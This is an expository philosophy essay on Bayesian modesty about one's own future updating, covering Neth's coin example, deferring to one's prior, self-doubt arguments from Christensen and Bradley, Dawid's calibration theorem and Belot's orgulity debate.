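# Modesty about one's own future credences: when an agent who may update badly should rely on her prior

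## What does it mean to expect to update badly?

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how degrees of belief should change with evidence. Its usual model of a learner is someone who revises her beliefs by one fixed rule whenever she learns something, and who is certain beforehand that she will. Real people have reason to doubt that they are like this. Someone who knows that she panics at medical results may expect her later opinions to be a worse guide than her present ones, even though she will have more information by then. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, calls a person modest if she assigns positive probability to not revising her beliefs by the rule. A modest person has to work out now how to treat the beliefs she will hold later, and when she would do better to rely on her present ones.

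### Credences and how to revise them

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1, and her credence in any claim should be the sum of her credences in the possibilities where it is true.

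An expectation is an average weighted by credence. A person who has credence 1/4 that she will win $8 and 3/4 that she will win nothing has an expectation of $2, even though $2 is not a possible outcome. She can form an expectation of any number she is unsure about, including her own future credence.

An agent's conditional credence, written p(A | E), is her credence in A on the supposition that E is true. It equals p(A and E) / p(E), provided p(E) is not zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, she has this credence whether or not she ever receives E as evidence.

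Conditionalization turns these suppositions into a rule for learning. When she learns E and nothing more, she adopts her old p(A | E) as her new credence in A. She can do this by setting her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplying the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If she was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another, she still is. This seems right, because E is true in both and so gives her no reason to favour either. Her credences before learning are her prior, and those afterwards are her posterior.

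The things she might learn form an evidence partition, a set of possible findings of which exactly one will turn out true, each with a credence above zero. The partition has to consist of what she could actually learn. In one of Neth's illustrations, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers a bettor an opinion about which horse will win. The bettor learns only which horse the stranger named, not whether it will win, because the stranger may be lying or clueless.

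The conditional probability p(A | E) describes the agent's attitude today towards A under the supposition that E, not what she will believe after learning E. Her future belief depends on her psychology at that time, which she can be unsure about now. In a passage that Neth quotes, Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, warned that a person's coming to know something might "for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". Neth models this possibility by treating the posterior as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. The only constraint is that after learning an event the agent is certain of that event.

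### Ann's coin

Neth illustrates this with a coin that is about to be flipped twice. Ann has no idea whether or how the coin is biased. Her prior credence in heads on the second flip is 1/2. Because the first flip is evidence about the bias, her credence in heads on the second flip is 2/3 conditional on heads on the first, and 1/3 conditional on tails.

These numbers follow from the rule of succession. If every possible bias starts out equally likely, then after s heads in n flips the credence in heads on the next flip should be (s + 1)/(n + 2). One head in one flip gives 2/3. The same assumption fixes Ann's credence in each sequence of two flips. The table shows these credences and how they change when the first flip lands heads.

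| Sequence | Ann's prior | If she conditionalizes on heads | If she overreacts to heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| heads, tails | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| tails, heads | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the update Ann fears. She suspects that after seeing one flip, she will become 0.9 confident that the next will land the same way, whether heads or tails. Her credence that this will happen is ε. It would be a large mistake, because by the rule of succession it takes eight heads in eight flips to justify 0.9 confidence in another head. Neth suggests that she might make it by neglecting what she believed before she looked, or by believing in streaks more than her evidence warrants.

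Representing this worry takes eight cases instead of four, because Ann may either conditionalize or overreact in each of the four sequences of flips. Neth assumes that, given the result of the first flip, whether Ann overreacts is independent of how the second lands. This assumption matters because if Ann moved to 0.9 only when the second flip was going to land heads, her overreactions would reliably predict heads, and she should welcome them.

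If ε is 1/4 and the first flip lands heads, Ann's expectation of her later credence in a second head is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0.9, or 0.725, which is higher than the 2/3 she now thinks correct. If the first flip lands tails, the corresponding figure is 0.275. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her overall expectation before the flip is 0.5, the same as her current credence. Checking only this average would miss the fault she foresees, which is that she may become too confident in whichever outcome she sees.

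Ann's modesty is a fact about her credences, not about how well she actually updates. She might conditionalize perfectly all her life and still reasonably not be certain that she will the next time. Someone else may be certain that she will conditionalize and then fail to.

### Bad updates and bad luck

Suppose the first flip lands heads, Ann conditionalizes and arrives at 2/3, and the second flip lands tails. She has made no mistake, since her own prior gave tails one chance in three after a first heads. Or suppose the coin in fact favours tails but came up heads anyway. Then her evidence was true but misleading (Neth uses "information" only for true information), and sound reasoning took her further from the facts. Both cases are bad luck, and even an agent who is certain she will conditionalize can expect some of it.

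Suppose Ann sees heads and jumps to 0.9 confidence that the second flip will land heads, and it does. Her credence was closer to the truth than 2/3 would have been, but it was still a bad update, because her prior conditional credences determine how much weight the evidence deserves, and they did not support 0.9. Ann overweights evidence when she moves further than those credences allow, and underweights it when she moves in the right direction but not far enough, as she would if seeing heads took her only to 0.55. People can also move in the wrong direction. In a companion example from Neth, the coin is known to be fair, so the first flip should leave Ann at 1/2, but she fears that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 0.9 confident in tails after seeing heads.

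Updating "badly" here means updating badly as judged by Ann's present credences, because she has nothing else to go by when she decides, before the flip, how far to trust what she will think after it. An onlooker who knows that the coin lands heads nine times in ten will think that 0.9 was the right answer all along, and if Ann's prior is foolish, conditionalizing will preserve its mistakes.

### Three uses of "modest"

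Philosophers use "modest" in several easily confused senses. Ann is modest in the sense that she doubts her future updating. Other writers call a person modest when she doubts that her current credences are rational. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, describes Jane, who has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone almost certainly slipped a drug into her tea. The drug is the imaginary "agnosticillin", which makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. Jane's tea was actually clean, and her credence is perfectly rational. But she cannot know this, and Carr concludes that she should be uncertain whether her evidence supports 0.5. She is certain that her credence *is* 0.5, and the case does not involve anything she will learn later.

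Carr distinguishes uncertainty about norms, such as which priors are rational, which updating policy is rational, or what one's evidence is, from uncertainty about how one in fact updates. Carr treats the latter as a matter of introspection, and Ann's worry is of this kind. She can be certain that a first head justifies a credence of 2/3 and still doubt that she will end up with that credence. Uncertainty about norms can also lead to uncertainty about how one will update. Neth points out that an agent who is sure she will be rational, but not sure that rationality requires conditionalizing, is not certain that she will conditionalize.

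*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea of doubt about present credences from a person reflecting on herself to any credences one might want to adopt, such as those of a better-informed friend or those that one's evidence supports. In the paper, any source of such credences is called an expert, and an expert is modest if it is less than certain that its own credences are the expert ones. In the simplest example, the evidence is ambiguous and there are two possible situations, a and b. In a, the rational credence that one is in a is 0.7; in b, it is 0.4. A rational person in a therefore gives 0.3 credence to being in b, and so to the possibility that the rational credence is 0.4.

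David Lewis uses "immodest" in a different sense in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. Such a method can be used to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself, and Lewis calls it immodest if it is at least as accurate as any rival by its own estimate. He compares inductive methods to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since nobody could go on fully trusting one that ranked a competitor above itself. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, but it is far from sufficient. Lewis gives the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees that it is.

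Dorst and colleagues describe their own sense of "modest" as orthogonal to Lewis's "immodest". Neth's sense is also independent of Lewis's. Ann's case shows this, because her conditional credences are a method of the kind Lewis describes. We can score a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the second flip lands heads and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Given a first head, Ann's prior gives a credence of 2/3 an expected score of 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9, or about 0.22. A credence of 0.9 has an expected score of about 0.28, and no other credence does as well as 2/3. So on this task her prior is immodest in Lewis's sense, though she is modest about updating. The jump to 0.9 looks to her like something to avoid because her prior ranks 2/3 above it.

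The ranking depends on the scoring rule. Christensen (2026) observes in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that if inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth, a person with a credence of 0.6 in heads should expect a credence of 1 to be more accurate than her own. On that measure, 0.9 would have a lower expected inaccuracy for Ann than 2/3 (about 0.37 against 0.44), and certainty would have a lower one still. Most people who want methods to be immodest prefer the squared measure, and this seems a good reason to do so. Deferring to peers or experts is modesty in a further, social sense. Christensen's main example is a philosopher who loses confidence when he reflects that equally qualified colleagues reject his views.

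### Deferring to one's prior

Deferring to one's prior means acting on the credences one has now rather than those one expects to hold later. Ann can do this and still learn from the result, because her prior includes not only her credence of 1/2 but also the 2/3 and 1/3, her present view of what each result would show.

Suppose that before the first flip she writes "if heads, 2/3; if tails, 1/3" on a card. The coin lands heads. She may now feel 0.9 sure of another head, but she acts on the card. She has used the evidence exactly as much as she thought right before she saw it, and whatever her credence is now, she chooses as someone who conditionalized would. Neth makes a similar point about medical tests. A patient may calmly judge beforehand that a positive result would raise the probability of serious illness a little, then raise it much more after seeing the result. If she defers to her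 prior, she still takes the result into account, but gives it only the modest weight she had judged it to deserve.

Acting on 1/2 however the coin lands is a cruder policy, since it ignores evidence that Ann considers informative. Its expected score on the squared measure is 0.25, which is worse than the card's 0.22 but better than the 0.28 from overreacting. So without the card, Ann would do better to ignore the flip if she were sure to overreact, but to look and risk overreacting if ε were below about 0.51. That threshold depends on the squared measure, and the bets that Neth offers her set a much lower one.

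The card covers only the results Ann thought of in advance. It also inherits any fault in her prior, which is why it would not help Jane. If the drug has already distorted Jane's credences, it will also distort the numbers she writes down. Ann's later self must also be willing to follow the card. Once her credence is 0.9, she will think that the card is wrong and that her earlier self was too cautious about what one flip can show. If she is going to ignore the card, her present conditional credences can't guide what she does after the flip, and her only options are to choose beforehand or not to look.

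## Must a rational agent be certain that she will conditionalize?

Ann needs her card only because she doubts that she will conditionalize. If rational agents had to be certain that they would conditionalize, her doubt would be irrational, and she should drop it instead of planning around it.

### A norm and a prediction

Let P_E be the credences an agent will actually hold after learning E, which she may be unsure about now. She is immodest about updating if she gives credence 1 to the claim that P_E = p(· | E) whichever E she learns, where the dot stands for any claim. Otherwise, she is modest.

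It is easy to assume immodesty without noticing. A proof about learning may set P_E equal to p(· | E) for every E in the evidence partition. This assumes that the agent is certain she will conditionalize, though it seems to assume only that she will. As Neth points out, her credences in the members of the partition sum to 1, so if the equation holds for each member, it holds in every situation she considers possible.

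The norm of conditionalization is a claim about how an agent should update her credences. She can accept it and still doubt that she will comply, just as she can accept that she should keep her promises without being certain that she will keep them all. She could also be certain that she will conditionalize without accepting the norm, for example if she does it out of habit and thinks it a bad habit.

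The prediction doesn't follow from the definition of conditional credence either. Ramsey's warning already suggested this, and the philosopher Ian Hacking said more bluntly in 1967 that the conditional probability "stands merely for the quotient of two probabilities" (quoted in Neth). Ann's 2/3, for example, is her present credence of 1/3 in two heads divided by her present credence of 1/2 in a first head. Some theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. But a basic conditional credence is still an attitude Ann has now, so the prediction doesn't follow on their view either.

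The laws of probability therefore neither require Ann to be certain that she will conditionalize nor forbid it. An argument that she must be certain, or that she must not be, needs a further premise.

### Reasons for doubt

Many Bayesians accept regularity, the principle that an agent should start with some positive credence in every consistent possibility. It is consistent that Ann will fail to conditionalize, so she should start with some credence that she will fail. This is Neth's quickest argument for modesty, and it has the most controversial premise. The usual objection to regularity comes from infinite cases. If a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a line, the points can't each have the same ordinary positive probability, because infinitely many of them would add up to more than 1. But failing to conditionalize covers every way an update could go wrong, rather than a single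 outcome like hitting one point, so someone can give up regularity for darts and still think that failure deserves some credence. A bigger limitation is that regularity doesn't determine how much. A credence of one in a trillion would satisfy it, and Ann could then ignore her doubt for almost any practical purpose.

A second argument is that "I will conditionalize" is an empirical claim. If Ann has a stroke that damages her brain before she sees the first flip, she will probably not conditionalize. She should not be certain that she won't have a stroke, so she should not be certain that she will conditionalize. Neth adds that the same is true of AI agents, and plausibly of any agent with a physical body. It would be odd to exempt Ann's claim because it is about herself. Christensen remarks in *Epistemic Akrasia* that we are parts of the world we think about, and that a belief about one's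 own age does not seem more peculiar than a belief about the age of one's house.

Taken literally, immodesty also requires an agent to be certain that her new credence will exactly match the one conditionalizing gives. If Ann moved to 0.667 instead of 2/3 after seeing heads, she would have failed to conditionalize. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) discusses Timothy Williamson's point that a person cannot tell a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.2000000001, and so should not be certain which she has. Christensen hesitates to apply this to ideal agents. For ordinary people, it makes modesty hard to avoid but not very interesting, since nobody needs a card to protect her from errors that small.

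Evidence of actual mistakes can justify a larger doubt. Psychologists have documented people neglecting prior probabilities and committing the gambler's fallacy, and Ann may remember doing so herself. In Neth's example, all her friends have committed the fallacy and she thinks she is like them in the relevant ways. She would be ignoring her evidence if she stayed certain that she will conditionalize. Unlike the argument from regularity, this one could support an ε of 1/4. But it depends on what she has learned about herself and others, so it cannot show that every rational agent must be modest.

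The last argument is that an immodest agent, who is certain she will conditionalize, could never learn otherwise by conditionalizing. Suppose Ann has a credence of 1/1000 that she will fail to conditionalize on the next flip. She then gets a laboratory report that she has taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. If she is 100 times as likely to get this report when she will fail as when she won't, conditionalizing on it raises her credence in failure to about 0.09. Had her credence started at zero, no number of such reports would have raised it. Writing F for failure and E for the evidence, p(F | E) is p(F and E) / p(E), and p(F and E) can never be larger than p(F).

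An immodest agent could escape this by not conditionalizing on the report, but a defender of immodesty can hardly recommend that. She could also give zero credence to ever receiving such a report. The ratio formula then leaves p(F | E) undefined, and someone who takes conditional probability as basic may set it as high as she likes. But laboratories sometimes send reports to the wrong person, and even a perfect agent could receive a false one, so nobody should be certain that she will never get one. This seems to be the best of Neth's general arguments because it doesn't rely on regularity. It requires only that some possible evidence should make Ann doubt herself.

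A strict subjectivist will accept none of these arguments. De Canson's thesis on what to believe about the unobserved discusses radical subjective Bayesianism, the view that rationality requires only logical omniscience (certainty of every logical truth). This view permits a person to start with zero credence in her own failure. Neth concedes this, but replies that the view also permits Ann's modesty, because a requirement to be immodest would go beyond the laws of probability too. That is enough for Ann, who needs modesty to be permissible but not required.

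### Could an ideal agent be certain of herself?

One view is that real people should doubt themselves but an ideally rational agent would not. Jordan Howard Sobel defended a version of this view in 1987. His "ideal intellects" are always certain, and right, about what their own credences are. They also trust their future credences and are certain that they are coherent (that their credences obey the laws of probability). Christensen argues in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007) that an agent with limited information could not rationally be so sure of herself.

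Sobel's main reason is that an ideal agent would be fully integrated and self-possessed, but he also argues from betting. Suppose an agent is coherent but only 99% sure of it. She will regard as fair a bet that pays her $99 if she is incoherent and costs her $1 if she is coherent. She is bound to lose the dollar, and a bookmaker could work this out from her credences alone. Christensen compares this with an ordinary Dutch book, a set of bets that an incoherent agent finds fair although they lose her money in every logically possible case. The bet on her own coherence loses only because she happens to be coherent, which the bookmaker knows and she does not. A bookmaker who knew that Ann would conditionalize could profit from her doubts in the same way, but that would not be evidence that she was irrational.

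Christensen then asks what could justify this certainty. An ideally rational agent reasons perfectly but does not know everything, so she would need some warrant for thinking that she is ideal. A spotless record is not enough, because someone can reason flawlessly for a time and then make a mistake. Introspection is not enough either, because some impairments go unnoticed. He allows that people may be entitled to presume that they are rational, but not to be certain of it. The point about records applies especially well to updating, since Ann doubts her next update.

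His main example creates a difficulty that hers does not. He imagines checking his proof of a theorem, T, after coffee with a friend. A colleague then tells him that the friend has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them prone to reasoning errors they don't notice. Even if he is one of the immune 1% and his proof is perfect, he should now have some credence that T is false. But the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so taking the warning seriously makes him incoherent. Christensen concludes that even the slightest possibility of error makes three ideals conflict: respecting logic, proportioning belief to evidence, and making one's beliefs fit one's view of how reliably one forms them. He calls this a Murphy's law for epistemology, because if something may have gone wrong in his thinking about T, then his belief about T already falls short of some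 ideal.

Ann avoids the conflict because "I will conditionalize" is not a logical truth, so she can give it a credence of 0.75 and still obey every law of probability. She would be in Christensen's position only if she doubted the arithmetic she uses to get 2/3 from 1/3 and 1/2. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, questions whether agents like her are non-ideal, since they may be perfect Bayesians.

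The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about Christensen's paper, holds that an ideal agent does not need reasoning to extend her knowledge, because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. If so, she does not rely on proofs that Jocko's drug could spoil. But she would still have to take in new evidence, and the update from her prior to her posterior could go wrong.

### Learning that one is impaired

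Ann has her doubts before she gets the evidence. Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, asks what an agent should believe if she already has the evidence and comes to think she can no longer reason from it. His answer casts doubt on the norm that she should conditionalize, as well as on the prediction that she will.

In Bradley's example, adapted from Christensen, David thinks on Saturday that an experimental result, E, would strongly support a hypothesis, G. On Sunday he learns E. On Monday he gets evidence that a drug is stopping him from making reliable inferences from E, and he also distrusts his memory of what he used to think, though in fact there is nothing wrong with him. Whether he takes a drug has no bearing on whether G is true, so if he conditionalizes he will stay at Sunday's credence of 0.9. Bradley argues that David should return to his prior of 0.5, as he would if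 he had forgotten E.

| David's credence | Saturday | Sunday, on learning E | Monday, if he forgets E | Monday, if he doubts his reasoning from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| in G given E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| in G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bradley supports the comparison with a story about Frank, who travels to Shangri-La by road or by sea depending on the toss of a fair coin. If he loses all memory of the journey when he arrives, his credence that he came by road should be 0.5. It should also be 0.5 if every visitor arrives with an apparent memory of the road, because then the memory is not evidence of how he travelled. Bradley thinks the same holds if Frank's memory is genuine but he cannot trust any inference from it. This last step is the hardest to accept, because Frank needs almost no reasoning to conclude from his memory of the road that he travelled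 on it. Partial doubt should have a partial effect, so if David were 50% sure that he could reason correctly from E, he should move his credence only halfway, to 0.7.

The assumption that David distrusts his memory matters because, without it, he could recall that his credence in G given E used to be 0.9 and defer to that, as Ann can with her card. If he has lost his old conditional credences, he may have to rely on what he believed before he got the evidence.

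But if David cannot remember Saturday's credences, it is not obvious how he can return to them. Bradley replies that the doubt is only about inferences from E, so David can work out his prior for G again the same way he first did. If he can't, he can average over the priors he thinks he may have had. He can also average over his guesses about what E shows. If he is 3/4 confident that the right credence in G given E is 0.9, and 1/4 confident that it is 0.5, he should end up at 0.8. He returns all the way to 0.5 only if he has no idea what to infer from E.

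According to Bradley, it is rational to conditionalize on E only if one is certain beforehand that learning E will be the only change in one's epistemic situation. Someone who might forget things or become impaired cannot be certain of that. This condition seems too strong. Taken strictly, it requires something close to immodesty and would excuse almost everyone from conditionalizing, since almost anyone might have a stroke. A weaker condition would handle David's case, namely that by the time he updates he has not gained reason to think he is impaired. Ann fears that she will overreact, but she should still move to 2/3 when she sees heads unless she has gained such a reason.

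### Planning to conditionalize, and doubting the rule

Some philosophers think that the arguments for conditionalization support only a norm of planning to conditionalize. The best-known accuracy argument, for instance, compares plans that assign a set of credences to each thing an agent might learn. People can plan to do something without believing that they will do it, as Neth notes, citing the philosopher of action Michael Bratman. Neth's example is planning to run a 10K race while thinking that one may not finish. If the norm is about planning, Ann already satisfies it, because her card sets out a plan to conditionalize, however likely she thinks she is to fail to carry it out.

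An agent may also doubt conditionalization itself. Neth mentions Igor Douven's work on an alternative rule, which Douven calls inference to the best explanation and which in some circumstances leads an agent to the truth faster than conditionalization does. This does not refute conditionalization, because speed is only one desirable feature of an updating rule. But it may justify some credence that conditionalizing is not always rational, and so some modesty about updating.

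Carr argues that this sort of doubt has no place in accuracy-first epistemology, which derives the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. An ideal agent who knows how to measure accuracy, and knows that she should maximize expected accuracy, can work out which updating rule is best, so she has nothing left to be unsure about. Carr allows that this may count against the accuracy-first approach. Another worry is that a theory of rationality undermines itself if it permits people to doubt that it is correct. Christensen replies in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* that the standard objections of this kind depend on principles that forbid epistemic akrasia (roughly, believing what one thinks it irrational to believe), and that there are good reasons to doubt those principles.

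Ann does not need to settle this dispute, because she is sure that conditionalization is the right rule. Someone who expects to depart from conditionalization only if she finds a better rule has no reason to write a card, because it would tie her to the rule she had rejected.

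## Should you expect your future credences to be well calibrated?

It is hard to observe whether someone has conditionalized. Calibration is easier to check, because it requires only a list of her credences and a list of what happened. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain, and so on for her other credences. Under some further assumptions, an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize must also be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, but Ann should expect that she won't be.

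### Dawid's theorem

The statistician Dawid proved this result in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). His forecaster starts with one probability distribution over everything she might ever observe. Each evening she remembers all the weather so far and forecasts the probability of rain tomorrow conditional on it. Someone then picks a test set of days, using any rule that settles each day's membership before that day's weather is known. Dawid calls such rules admissible.

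According to the theorem, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that if the test set grows without limit, the gap between the proportion of its days that are rainy and her average forecast for all its days shrinks to zero. For example, if the test set consists of the days on which she forecast about 30%, she is certain that in the long run it will rain on about 30% of them.

The proof treats her errors as payoffs in a fair game. Her error on a given day is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. The evening before, her expectation of this error is zero, because if it were positive she would have forecast a higher number. Choosing days in advance doesn't change this, so her expected total error over the chosen days is also zero.

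Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. A single error has a variance (expected squared distance from its mean) of at most 1/4, so the nth term has a variance of at most 1/(4n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the variance of the sum is at most π²/24, or about 0.41. By the martingale convergence theorem, the running total of a fair game with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

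The rule for picking days must not use the day's own weather, or it could pick only dry days and make every forecast above zero look too high. It can use anything else, so the theorem is stronger than a claim about calibration alone. In an example from *Calibeating*, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but only the second is useful. The first fails a test on just the odd-numbered days, which are either all rainy or all dry. Dawid's forecaster is certain that she will pass that test too.

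The theorem does not require her distribution to be sensible. Joseph Kadane points out, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd day and on no even day is coherent. She is also certain that she is calibrated, although at least one of her forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

### Why Dawid found this disturbing

Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. By her own probabilities, whether the maximum exceeds her figure each day is like an independent toss of a fair coin. If it does so on 80 of the first 100 days, something has happened to which she gave a chance of less than one in a billion. Yet she must still give a chance of 1/2 to the maximum exceeding tomorrow's figure, since she took the record into account when she chose that figure.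 To correct her forecasts for past miscalibration, she would have to give the same event two probabilities on the same evidence.

Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible forecaster would rule out being miscalibrated herself. Dawid accepts a version of regularity on which every possibility worth taking seriously deserves some positive credence, and he saw that his theorem conflicts with it. He suggested that a forecaster should treat her own distribution as a hospital treats a statistical system for diagnosis, relying on it while it works and changing it when its record turns bad, though he admitted that this is incoherent. He also wondered whether a coherent distribution could include corrections for its own record from the start. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes 1985) showed that none can.

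Kadane was less worried. A forecaster with a complete distribution has already stated how she would respond to every possible record, so he asks why any particular record should change her mind. He adds that nobody could state such a distribution, because it would have to cover every future discovery in meteorology. This seems the best explanation of why recalibrating looks so reasonable, since a real person who wants to revise her forecasts after a bad run probably never had a complete distribution to stick to.

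### Where Ann escapes

Ann can be coherent and still be certain that her future credences will be miscalibrated. Suppose she repeats her experiment every day with a new coin, and after the first flip states her credence that the second will match it. As before, she expects to overreact at random a quarter of the time, saying 0.9 instead of 2/3. Her present conditional credence in a match is 2/3 whether or not she overreacts, so she is certain that in the long run the flips will match on only about 67% of the days when she says 0.9. Over all the days, her stated credence will average 0.725, but the flips will match only about 67% of the time.

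This is consistent with Dawid's theorem, because the theorem is about conditional probabilities, which in Ann's case are the numbers on her card. Dawid's forecaster announces those numbers by definition, but Ann may not. Unlike his forecaster, she can also discount what she announces without being incoherent.

Modesty about updating lets Ann doubt what she will think later, but she remains certain that her present conditional credences, if she followed them, would be calibrated in the long run. Yet if all the coins are fair, the second flip will match the first only half the time, and the card's 2/3 will always be too high. Ann's prior gives this outcome a probability of zero because it treats the coins as unrelated. A wider prior that allowed for a mint that makes only fair coins would let her learn from the record, but the theorem applies to that prior too, so she would still be certain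 of its long-run calibration.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this kind of certainty is a defect in Bayesianism. In his main example, an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After each digit, she states her credence that the string is periodic, meaning it repeats one block of digits forever. She succeeds if her credence eventually reaches the correct side of 1/2 and stays there. She is open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would take her credence to 1/2 or above and others would take it below 1/2.

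An open-minded agent can always meet a string that makes her change her mind endlessly, or, in Belot's term, flummoxes her. For example, the string might repeat a block until she thinks it is probably periodic, then turn to noise until she thinks it probably isn't, then repeat everything so far until she changes her mind again, and so on.

He argues that these strings are typical. His measure of size is topological, so it depends on which strings are close together (those that share a long opening stretch) and not on how probable they are. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite block of digits to a string, and the first player wins if the resulting infinite string belongs to a certain set. The set is "meagre", or negligibly small, exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. The set of strings on which an open-minded agent succeeds is meagre, because on every turn the second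 player can add digits that push the agent's credence above 1/2 and then below it. Failure is therefore typical in this sense, even though the agent gives it a probability of zero.

Calibration fails in the same way. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or more, the forecaster will be badly calibrated. Belot uses this strategy to show that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences of weather, though Dawid's theorem implies that each of them is certain she will be well calibrated.

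Every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on typical strings, so Belot does not blame Bayesians for failing. He objects that Bayesianism does not allow a person to prefer her prior to any other and still think she might be unlucky in the data she gets. Such a person fears bad luck rather than bad updating like Ann's.

### Four replies

Belot's charge assumes that if failure is typical, that is a reason to take it seriously. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that it isn't. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2 with probability 1, but the set of sequences in which it does so is meagre. In a typical sequence, the proportion keeps swinging between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1. A person who gave zero credence to every meagre set would be certain of these swings whatever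 evidence she saw, which is at least as dogmatic as anything Belot complains about.

Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong and that a better version of his argument is available.

Bayesianism might permit an agent to be certain of success without requiring her to be. Cisewski and colleagues show that topological size is a poor guide to how likely failure is, but they do not show why an agent who rejects that guide mustn't still give failure some small credence. They prefer to judge modesty by whether an agent's opinions would merge with other people's as shared evidence accumulates. This is a useful test of dogmatism, but it would not detect Ann's problem, because it assumes that everyone conditionalizes.

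Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that the certainty comes from an optional assumption, countable additivity. This is the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. An agent who rejects it can be certain that a coin will change its bias at some toss while giving zero probability to the change happening at any particular toss. In Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, the coin either starts at 10% heads and changes to 90%, or starts at 90% and changes to 10%. After a long run with about 10% heads, the agent becomes confident that the long-run frequency will be 90%. If it is actually 10%, she converges on the wrong answer.

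Cisewski and colleagues object that the agent is certain at every stage that the coin has yet to change, so she always expects her opinion to be right. She goes wrong only after the change, and she gives zero credence to ever having seen that many tosses. Elga's reply shows that the laws of probability, without countable additivity, allow humility. But in this example the humility comes from a strange belief about when the coin will change, which is not what worried Belot.

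Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise credences. He represents an agent's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one, and compares the set to a parliament, whose view can differ from its members' views. The agent succeeds only if, from some point on, every function in the set is on the correct side of 1/2. Weatherson constructs a set that is open-minded about whether the string is periodic and in which every function assigns probability at least 1/2 to the agent's failing. Each function still assigns probability 1 to its own success, so the modesty is only about the set as a whole. The construction proves that open-mindedness and modesty are consistent, which was his aim, but he concedes that no rational person would have these credences, that they are modest about only one question,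 and that the modesty disappears once the string has shown a certain amount of repetition.

Simon Huttegger has given two answers. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry mostly goes away if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. A million digits will settle whether a string repeats for its first million digits, but not whether it repeats for ever. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, concedes that standard probability theory cannot adequately express this difference, and proposes a nonstandard framework instead. In a talk at LSE, he explained that an agent in this framework expects to converge only on hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate. This seems the most satisfying reply, because the agent doubts that she will converge in the cases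 where Belot's examples suggest she should doubt it. But it gives up the claim that the standard theorem was harmless as it stood.

### The short run

A forecaster can expect to be well calibrated without being certain that she will be by any particular date. If she is sure she will conditionalize and gives rain a probability of exactly 30% on each of ten days, her credence that it will rain on exactly three of them is only about 0.27. Over a hundred such days, she should be about 95% confident that the proportion of rainy days will fall between roughly 21% and 39%. She expects the proportion to be closer to 30% the more such days there are.

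Weatherson gives an even smaller example. An agent will see the first of three binary digits and wants to know whether the three contain more 1s than 0s. If she gives equal credence to all eight strings, then whichever digit she sees, she will be 3/4 confident of the answer it supports. She therefore has a credence of 1/4 that she will end up favouring the wrong answer, which is neither incoherent nor immodest.

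Whether you should expect to be calibrated also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that a coherent agent who learns each outcome before making her next forecast always expects to be calibrated in the long run. If she does not learn the outcomes and regards the events as interchangeable, she expects calibration only if she also regards them as independent.

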